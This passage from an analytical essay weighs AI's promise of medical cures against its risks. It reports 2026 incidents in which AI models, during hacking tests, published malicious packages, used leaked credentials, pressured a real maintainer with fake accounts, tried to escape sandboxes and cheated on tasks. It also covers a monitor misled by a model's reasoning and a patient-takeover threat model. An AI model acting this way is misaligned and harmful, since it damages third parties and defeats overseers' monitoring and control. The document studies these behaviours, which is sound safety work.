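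In principle, such a system blocks some harmless biology, but only for users who aren't trusted. Deciding whom to trust is difficult. Anthropic could start with companies that had large security teams, but Trump and colleagues point out that the people who would respond to an outbreak are scattered among universities, hospitals, public-health laboratories and companies in many countries. If a developer favors the institutions it already knows, a good virologist in a small laboratory may have to work with a worse tool. Assessing a biological risk may also take weeks or months, whereas a software company can often repair a flaw quickly, so Trump and colleagues consider the 30 days of early access in a June 2026 White House order on cybersecurity too short for biology.

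How well the limits hold depends on the model and the question. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses from 2025 models, despite the safeguards. They were answering scientific test questions, which can look innocent. Someone who openly asked for a weapon would probably have met more refusals, but a careful terrorist would also try to make their questions look innocent. Limits on access apply only to models that a company keeps on its own computers, and freely downloadable models tend to trail the best closed ones by only months.

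Suppose unrestricted access to a cure-finding AI would have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic misuse. To stay within the earlier limit of about 2%, restrictions would have to cut that risk by at least four-fifths, even if there were no chance of losing control of the AI. Restrictions might achieve this as long as only a few companies could build such an AI.

Restricting who can use an AI doesn't change what the AI can do, so it doesn't protect anyone if the AI acts on its own. Filtering the training data can remove only what people have already written or measured, so it protects people only if the AI can't work out the missing knowledge itself. An AI that could end aging would have to discover a great deal that nobody knows yet, by reasoning about living things and learning from experiments, so it could probably also work out much of what its makers had left out. An optimist who expects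 the cures to come from such an AI can't rely on it lacking dangerous knowledge, and has to argue that it will behave well and that its owners will keep it away from people who would misuse it.

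## Whether more capable AI behaves worse

An AI able to end aging might also be able to cause a catastrophe, but whether it did would depend partly on its disposition. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear such a catastrophe contradict themselves. In his view, they imagine an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, but so foolish that it causes a disaster by misunderstanding a simple request.

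In one of the stories Pinker mocks, engineers tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. He replies that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and weighing one goal against others. He also doubts that people clever enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of everything without testing it. If he is right, AI should make fewer of these mistakes as it becomes more capable. A machine that understood aging would also understand that its makers wanted to stay alive.

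### Knowing what people want

Russell's cancer scenario, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumors to speed up the trials, holds even if the AI understands the request perfectly. Pinker could object that nobody who asks for a cure wants that, and an AI able to run trials on the whole human race would indeed know it. But if training has left the AI with the aim of finding a cure as fast as possible, it could predict how horrified people would be and go ahead anyway, because their horror has no bearing on its aim. Similarly, a telephone fraudster may understand what a lonely pensioner wants better than her family does, and use that understanding to rob her.

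Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Pinker accepts something close to it. He writes in the same book that being smart is different from wanting something, and he concludes that a very intelligent machine would have no particular reason to want to rule anyone. The thesis supports his optimism less than he thinks, since it allows a brilliant AI to have terrible goals as well as harmless ones. Pessimists sometimes read too much into it too, since it doesn't establish which combinations training is likely to produce.

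Telling an AI to do what people mean works only if it already aims to follow instructions as intended. Developers have to instill that aim through training, before the system is capable enough to help them get it right. If they get it slightly wrong, a later, more capable version might clearly recognize the error and still not try to correct it.

Pinker's point still counts against stories that depend on an AI taking instructions too literally. Early versions of these stories mostly imagined programmers trying to write human values in code. Language models instead learn what people mean from vast amounts of human writing, and developers can then describe the behavior they want in ordinary language, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. Teaching a model what people want has turned out to be the easier part, but whether it will act on what it has learned is a separate question. In 2026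 researchers got some unusually direct evidence on that question.

### Four break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to hack into a fictional company and find hidden text, the flag. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the filters that normally stop Claude from hacking, which is standard in such tests.

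The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The model read that someone at the fictional company would install a certain software package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It decided to register the name and upload malicious code under it. It needed an email account to do this, and most email accounts required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. Seeking money in order to find a piece of text is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. The model eventually found a free, disposable email address and published the package.

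Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which routinely scan new packages for malicious code. One scanner leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it could reach was a simulation. To test whether it could tell the difference, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. It could recognize the real internet but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

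The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three steps since.

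The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was taking part, because its name nearly matched the fictional company's. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In replays, it engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time, compared with 23% when a banner said that access was forbidden and never when an operator told it so. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognized a real company's name, but in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a task that had become impossible, but the command for giving up didn't work, and the model went on to break into a stranger's computer.

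Anthropic attributes the models' behavior to recklessness about harm and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that any of the models tried to hide what they had done, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the flag. Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity, and the models were very far from the second. But they did real harm to strangers while pursuing an ordinary task, though nobody had given them a malicious goal.

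### The maintainer who was real

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

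As in the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 had called its target simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting that mistake would stop the attack. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary from just before the attack, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with another program faking the results of its actions, or stopped it and asked about the situation.

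With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If Pinker's argument were right, a model able to describe the harm so accurately would avoid it. The model evidently understood the harm, but that understanding did not control what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training worked better on direct questions than on long, difficult tasks, though they didn't know enough about the training to check. Five of the other six models they compared also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. A model's answer to a question can be a poor guide to what it does on a task, so Thorstad's exchange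 with GPT-4o, which refused to give anyone tumors, deserves even less weight than it seemed to.

An optimist can fairly object that the replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected this was right. Järviniemi and colleagues think the suspicion had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5, but they can't rule out a larger effect. The behavior is still worrying if the model thinks anything is allowed in a simulation, because it has already mistaken the real world for one.

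### How much models differ

If greater capability by itself made AI behave worse, the most capable models should have the worst records. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran simulations of its own. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted limits, and in another, the model could not finish a task without getting out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it worked. Four of the models took part in all three tests:

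| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Did something severely harmful in an exercise with no permitted solution | Tried to get out of its sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models and behaved far better than Mythos 5. But its misconduct rate was about 0.3% in one test and 33% in another, so no single figure measures how well a model behaves. Anthropic's test counted a wider range of acts, such as faking an identity, and used an AI examiner that tried to provoke bad behavior.

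Anthropic also ran the sandbox test on four of its other models. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 56%, Opus 4.7 in 48% and Sonnet 5 in 26%. Mythos 5.1, which was more capable than any of them, never tried. All eight models came from one company, so knowing the developer isn't enough to predict how a model will behave.

AISI has also measured cheating, which it defines as breaking a task's rules or going outside its limits to reach the goal. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model cheated some of the time, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. For example, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI infers that how a model behaves depends heavily on how its developer trains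 it.

Comparisons between finished models can't prove that, because the models differ in many ways. Anthropic has better evidence from training a variant of a single model, Opus 4.8, on exercises that encouraged it to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. In a simplified re-creation of the attack on Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other released models never did. The researchers had deliberately made the hacking easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill.

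Training can also improve a model. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic had some exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting that. It trained one version with them and one without. Weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released that one as Mythos 5. It now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. When researchers later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with more exercises of this kind, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. (Lower is better.)

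These results weaken both the claim that an AI able to find the cures would have a bad disposition just because it was so capable and the hope that its capability alone would give it a good one. Anthropic unknowingly chose a more convenient product over a safer one, which resulted in its worst-behaved recent model.

### Whether testing catches it

Pinker was right that developers would test their systems. Anthropic tests the alignment of all its models, and its published reports had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness. In a business test, for instance, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical but then rationalized doing it. Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' login details.

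Even so, Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misconduct this serious, partly because the company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

The tests also let the models reach real systems. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that ordinary precautions will control AI whatever its disposition. Anthropic acknowledges that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

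Monitoring has weaknesses too. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to an AI monitor that reviews agents' work afterward, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Apparently, reasoning that persuades an AI can also persuade its monitor, even if the AI doesn't intend it to.

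Misconduct also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that proposed code for matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. However, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models for behavior closer to what pessimists fear. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research while working as a coding assistant inside an AI company.

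### Good behavior from inability

A weak model may behave well only because it can't do much harm. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of models that had not completed an attack. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but this seems to have been due more to those obstacles than to any objection to causing harm.

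More capability would remove such obstacles without changing the disposition. The rate at which OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain the rise. The 32% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fake, so it may have treated the exercise as a game.

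Even if the rate of misconduct stayed the same, each case could do more damage. A model with Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws can do more damage with one bad decision than GPT-3 could have done with a thousand. In an earlier AISI test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach AISI's own systems by running code on an outside service. It failed because AISI had built those systems securely. A more skilled model with the same disposition might have succeeded.

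### What a clean record can prove

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2% of its runs in the 100 exercises. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and misbehaved much less. Opus 5.5, the only model of the seven that never attacked in the replay, sometimes wrote that it might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from being better at recognizing tests. Opus 5.5's perfect score doesn't establish that it would behave as well when it thinks nobody is checking.

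A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things that it would refuse to do to real people. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only in runs where they had written, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

None of these rates can be used as the chance of catastrophe in the earlier calculation. The limit of about 2% for someone fairly confident of the cures covers everything a capable AI does over the whole period, whereas the 11.4% for GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests is per run. At that rate, a million tasks would include about 114,000 cases of cheating. Nearly all of them might be trivial, such as looking up an answer, and these would not add up to a catastrophe. But a very small chance of serious misconduct in each task could become a large one across the millions of copies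 that Amodei expects.

Tests also have trouble showing how an AI would behave if it could take over, which is the situation that matters most. No model today could win a conflict with humanity, so an AI with bad aims would have much the same reason to behave well as one with good aims. Like Alexander's robot, which bakes cake until it is safe to make crystals, an AI with bad aims would gain nothing by revealing them early. Researchers can describe a scenario in which the AI is able to take over and see what it does, but an AI clever enough to take over may also be clever enough to notice that the scenario is made up.

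The evidence from 2026 is still somewhat relevant to that situation. The misconduct that researchers found looks more like an excessive drive to finish the task than a long-term plot, and Anthropic thinks current methods can probably correct it. If future failures are similar, developers will see many small ones before any large one and can learn from them. Anthropic is not as confident about extremely powerful models, and calls robustly aligning them an unsolved problem.

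Amodei hopes that looking inside a model will reveal what its behavior doesn't show. Anthropic tried this on the Mythos 5 incident with a tool that translates the activity inside the network into ordinary sentences. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of those (19%) the tool produced a description suggesting that the model had registered the surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions. The tool would have to become far more reliable before anyone could use it to decide whether to trust an AI that had something to hide.

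## Whether the danger would arrive before the cures

An AI could gain the ability to cure and the ability to harm at the same time, yet people might feel the effects years apart. To show that a drug slows aging, researchers have to recruit volunteers and wait to see how they fare. Someone who wants to shut down a power grid doesn't need volunteers and learns the result immediately. If the delays in medicine don't also hold back harm, a catastrophe could come first and prevent the cures from arriving, even if optimists are right about what AI can do.

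### What a cure needs besides intelligence

Amodei agrees that even a country of geniuses could not cure people just by thinking. His essay on the cures lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals don't grow faster when the scientist is smarter. Another is missing data. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories, and a superintelligence might not be much better at choosing between them without data from a larger accelerator. The other three are that some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, that laws and customs restrict what people may do to each other, and that nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around some of these limits in time, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

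Critics mostly point to missing data. Transformer reports that cancer is more than 200 different diseases, and that none of them has a dataset comparable to the protein structures AlphaFold learned from. Measuring a cell's contents kills it, so a biopsy can't show how a tumor changes over time. Old laboratory records are often so disorganized that the chemist Derek Lowe doubts anyone can clean them up.

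Aging may be even harder to cure. Language models learned from billions of examples of writing, and users could rate an answer within seconds. Nobody has billions of detailed records of people aging, and it can take decades to find out whether a treatment works. Some critics conclude that even a superintelligence would not solve aging in a few years, because the data it would need do not exist.

That is a strong argument against an AI that only reads, but a virtual biologist that directed experiments could collect some of the missing data itself. Roundworms, which are often used to study aging, live only a few weeks, so an AI could learn quickly what keeps a worm alive. But much of what works in a worm will do nothing for a person. Even mice are a poor guide. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Javorsky said that at least 90% of the treatments that work against cancer in mice do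 not help people. The animals most like us give the most relevant results, but they also live the longest. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to measure primate lifespans at scale. He added that robots still struggle with laboratory work that requires many small decisions, such as handling wriggling mouse pups, so for now an AI would need people for that work.

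Human trials are slower still. Javorsky said that most trials for diseases like cancer and Alzheimer's have to follow people for five or six years, and that AI can design more drugs but can't supply more patients to test them on. COVID vaccines were developed much faster because an infected person shows symptoms within about 7 to 10 days, and because scientists had already been working on the underlying technology for more than a decade.

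Patients may not get a drug even after a successful trial. CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer, costs more than $400,000, largely because technicians make each dose for one person. Companies have also abandoned promising new antibiotics, some of which AI discovered. Doctors would keep a new antibiotic in reserve for infections that resist older drugs, so it would never earn enough to pay for its approval.

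### How fast a trial can go

Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge study to distinguish its effect from chance. He expects AI to design much better drugs, which could go from start to finish in about a year. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

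In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, calls this view flawed. She argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. In Transformer's report, she points out that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it any quicker to prove that it works.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows where each of them is right. Suppose researchers give a drug to half of a group of 70-year-olds and a placebo to the rest, and that 2% of the placebo group die each year. If the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, then by the standard formula for planning trials, the researchers need to observe about 380 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That would take about 27 years with 1,000 volunteers, but only a little over two with 10,000. If the drug halves the death rate, they need only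 about 65 deaths, which would take about five months with 10,000 volunteers.

A trial can quickly show that a very good drug works, as Amodei says. But the calculation assumes that the drug works at once, and one that only slowed aging might take years to affect the death rate. Some outcomes also take a fixed time to observe, however large the effect or the number of volunteers. It takes five years to observe a five-year remission, and no trial could show directly that people will live to 150 until some people had done so.

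For aging, then, a fast trial needs a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that stands in for the outcome people care about. Amodei guesses that the most important thing the field lacks is a biomarker that stays reliable even when people design drugs to improve it. Transformer notes that this is somewhat circular, because AI could help validate biomarkers that would speed up human trials, but the data would have to come from human trials at their present speed. Three rounds of trials with the follow-up Javorsky describes would take 15 to 18 years, well beyond the 5 to 10 that Amodei allows, so his forecast for aging depends on somebody finding a reliable biomarker early.

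In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubts that anyone can be confident there are no shortcuts, because AI would put many times more intellectual labor into the problem than our whole civilization has put into any topic. This is a good reason not to treat the limits on medicine as permanent, but the same labor could also go into getting around whatever limits harm.

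### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Transformer found in August that no drug labeled as discovered by AI had reached the market. That still appears to be true, though one candidate is close. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has begun a priority review of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and should decide by mid-March 2027. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns the drug, has results from nearly 3,000 patients. Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026) reported in June that 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on an existing pill that acts on the same protein.

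Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Its discoverers relied on software that simulates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which some people call AI and others call computational chemistry. Biologists also knew about the target already.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label but is further from approval. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes it steadily harder to breathe. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, people taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air at the end than at the start, while people taking a placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. Each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so a larger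 trial could give a very different result. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reported in July that the drug was moving to Phase III, the large trials that regulators normally require before approval. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient in the Phase III trial had taken a dose.

Two days earlier, the company had made the bolder suggestion that rentosertib might reverse biological age. *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) announced a study of six "aging clocks," formulas that estimate a person's biological age from proteins. Amodei hopes for this kind of biomarker, but the clocks have the weakness he worries about, because a drug that helped diseased lungs might change those proteins without slowing aging anywhere else. Griffin (2026), in the physician's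 newsletter *The Arising — November 10, 2026*, sensibly points out that the decisive tests are still whether patients breathe better and whether the drug is safe.

These drugs show that software can help find good molecules, but they still have to go through the usual trials. Zasocitinib's key result came quickly because anyone can see within 16 weeks whether skin has cleared. Researchers have no similarly quick way to tell whether a treatment for aging works.

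### Whether the same limits hold back harm

Harmful projects also need physical work, time and other people's cooperation, but in very different amounts. The entries here are rough judgments, not measurements:

| Project | Physical work | Time before it takes effect | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Almost none | Hours to weeks | Nobody's, though it may rely on someone's mistake |
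| Engineered pathogen | Laboratory work with special materials | Probably months to make, then weeks or months to spread | Suppliers, who may refuse |
| Takeover by AI | Running power stations, factories and weapons, or controlling the people who do | Unknown, perhaps years | Many people's, whether they give it freely, for money or because the AI deceives them |
| Therapy for aging | Animal studies, human trials and mass production | Years to decades | Volunteers, regulators, doctors and patients |

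A cyberattack faces the fewest obstacles. An attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target's software and find out immediately whether an attempt worked. Developers can train AI on the same fast feedback, so AI is likely to become good at hacking long before it becomes good at curing aging. But defenders can also respond quickly. PyPI, for instance, took down Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour. It would also be hard to cause a catastrophe with a cyberattack alone. To kill vast numbers of people, an attacker would probably have to keep power or water off for a long time while engineers tried to restore it.

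Engineering a pathogen is hard for some of the same reasons as developing a drug. Both require delicate laboratory work, and most of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed at it. An attacker would also struggle to predict how a new pathogen would behave in people, for the same reason that treatments that work in mice usually fail in people. Anyone who tested it on people first would risk alerting the authorities.

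However, an attacker can tolerate failure far better than a drug company. A drug with a 10% chance of working is a poor investment, and regulators won't approve it until the company has proved that it works. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would not wait for proof before releasing a pathogen, and even a 10% chance of causing a pandemic would make that pathogen a terrible danger. The attacker also doesn't need the victims' consent or have to worry about side effects. COVID's short incubation period made vaccines quick to test, but it also helped the virus spread around the world months before anyone had a vaccine.

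Optimists can also take some comfort from this case, because the medicines most useful against an engineered pathogen might arrive well before a cure for aging if governments paid for them in advance. Infections appear quickly, so vaccines and antiviral drugs are among the treatments that AI could help prove effective soonest.

The takeover is the hardest case to judge. It might need at least as much trial and error as a cure. No AI has data on successful takeovers to learn from, and human societies are probably among the systems Amodei considers too complex to predict far ahead. An AI could practice hacking in private, but it couldn't practice overthrowing governments without someone noticing. Researchers can try again after a failed drug trial, but a failed takeover would prompt people to shut the AI down and examine every copy of it. Anyone who thinks even a superintelligence would need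 decades to solve biology has some reason to think it would also struggle to overpower eight billion people.

But only some of Amodei's limits restrict an AI that wants power. Consent and the law slow medicine down because doctors respect them, but an AI with bad aims would not. It could also behave well and wait, and people might give it control of laboratories, computer networks and factories because it was useful there. The search for cures would be one of the best reasons to do so. A reader commenting on an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective describes such a takeover as one that "we give to it." Obstacles that would stop a sudden coup might do little against an AI that people had already put in charge.

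A patient AI would also have little reason to attack people before the cures arrived. Like Alexander's cake-baking robot, it would do the work people wanted until it no longer needed their approval. People might get several years of excellent medicine first, but that would not prove the AI was safe.

### What the wait adds to the risk

Whether the danger would arrive before the cures depends on the harm. AI could contribute to a serious cyberattack, and probably to an engineered pathogen, long before it cures aging, but nobody has good grounds for saying when an AI takeover would become possible. If any of these catastrophes can come early, slow medical progress makes the optimist's position harder to defend, because people have to survive longer alongside a dangerous AI before the cures arrive.

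Suppose an AI appears that could find the cures but could also cause a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year from then on. If the cures take ten years to reach patients, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If they take twenty, it is about 18%. For the chance to be only 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1% if the cures take ten years, or 0.05% if they take twenty.

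A constant yearly risk is a simplification. The risk might fall as people learned to control the AI and built defenses, or rise as more groups obtained such an AI. But an optimist can't use the difficulty of clinical trials as a general reason for calm, because what delays the cures may not delay the danger by the same amount. They have to show that the particular harm they have in mind would also be slow.

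### Great danger and few cures

Some critics of the industry believe the opposite, that AI is extremely dangerous and won't deliver the cures. Tristan Harris, who hosts the Center for Humane Technology podcast, asked Javorsky whether companies were selling "a false promise to justify a dangerous race." An optimist may see this as the same inconsistency in reverse, because a superintelligence too weak to cure cancer would seem too weak to fear.

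The pairing is consistent if the obstacles to the cures don't also prevent the harm. A critic can think that AI will break into computer systems within hours while cancer trials still take six years. In the notation used earlier, P(K) can be low and P(H) high, because an AI that cures nobody can still cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares are also consistent in holding that a superintelligence could cure aging but that nobody would live to benefit.

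Critics go wrong when they apply a limit only to the benefits. Javorsky stresses that biology lacks basic laws. If that prevents AI from designing a cure, it should also make it harder for AI to design a new pathogen that behaves as intended. She could correctly reply that a cure has to be far more precise, but the difficulty should still somewhat lower her estimate of the danger from new pathogens, though not from hacking. Critics make a worse mistake if they judge the benefits by today's chatbots and the danger by a future superintelligence, which is the reverse of the optimist's switch between AlphaFold and the virtual biologist.

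Critics can also go wrong by comparing AI's benefits at one date with its dangers at another. *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote for The Intrinsic Perspective in July 2024, comes close to this. Hoel cited reports that AI had made no visible difference to productivity in rich countries. He suggested that AI learns best where data are plentiful, and that work that produces a lot of data, such as internet commentary, tends not to be worth much. Yet he thought AI had brought a lasting risk, arguing that humans dominate the Earth because they are intelligent, so creating something equally or more intelligent is dangerous in the long run. He concluded that humanity was getting a bad trade.

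Hoel did not think disaster was near. He wrote that it might take 100 years, and that AI systems so far did not appear especially inclined to seek power. So he was weighing a danger that might come at any time in the next century against benefits that had not come by mid-2024. A fair comparison would also count any benefits that come during that century, including cures.

Hoel's readers noticed the problem. One could not imagine an AI that posed a real risk of doom without being very good at something useful, such as writing software. Another thought that powerful, independent AI would be the main source of both risk and productivity, so the lack of economic benefits was evidence that the risk had not risen much either. A reply apparently from Hoel granted that the two should grow together in theory, but said they looked "pretty decoupled so far." Another commenter answered that by the same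 standard of evidence, both were basically zero. One defense of treating them differently was that people can look up economic growth but cannot confirm the absence of a risk that way.

That last point justifies more uncertainty about the danger than about the benefits, but it doesn't justify a high estimate of the danger. Hoel's trade could still be bad even if the benefits eventually arrived, because economic growth is no use if humanity is extinct. But to make that case, he would have to compare the danger and the benefits over the same period.

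Events since 2024 have favored Hoel's readers. Hoel wrote that capable agents, which did not yet exist, would be the most important test of whether intelligence leads AI to seek power. Such agents now exist, and in 2026 some broke into real organizations while others proved famous theorems. None showed the long-term drive for power that Hoel had in mind, and none has cured a disease. But useful and harmful abilities grew over the same two years in the same general-purpose models, and both first became impressive in work that a computer can do and check without waiting to see how a human body responds.

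## Whether people who hope for cures see less risk

An optimist who pictures a virtual biologist when thinking about cures and AlphaFold when thinking about danger is making a reasoning mistake. But people could also come to believe that AI will cure diseases and that it will be safe with hardly any reasoning, just because they like AI. Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in how people judge other technologies, such as nuclear power and food preservatives.

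### The affect heuristic

People tend to rate the technologies they consider most useful as low in risk. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that this pattern was robust and depended on a person's overall opinion of the technology. People who liked a technology tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

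Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explained this by a mental shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Weighing evidence takes effort, so people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by whether they feel it is good or bad. Finucane and colleagues think this misleads people because risk and benefit actually tend to go together. A useful thing may be safe or dangerous, but societies seldom tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement, and cigarettes are an exception.

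Another possible explanation was that someone asked how risky X-rays are might think it through, subtract the benefits and report what was left. Hurrying people should weaken the pattern if this kind of careful thought produced it, and strengthen it if feeling did.

Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 psychology students in Australia, who rated 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Some students could take as long as they liked, while others had about five seconds per rating. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A negative correlation means that students who rated an item as more beneficial tended to rate it as less risky. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. The experiment was small, though, and the difference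 between the groups was only borderline significant when the researchers instead calculated one correlation for each student (−0.33 on average without time pressure and −0.45 with it).

In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each and rated them again. Each student read about either the risks or the benefits. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits. The passages changed the intended rating in about half of the cases. In 45% of those cases the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts, and in 23% it moved the opposite way.

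Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of passage had the predicted effect on the rating they didn't mention:

| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Perceived risk falls | −0.62 |
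| The benefits are low | Perceived risk rises | −0.14 |
| The risks are high | Perceived benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Perceived benefit rises | +0.74 |

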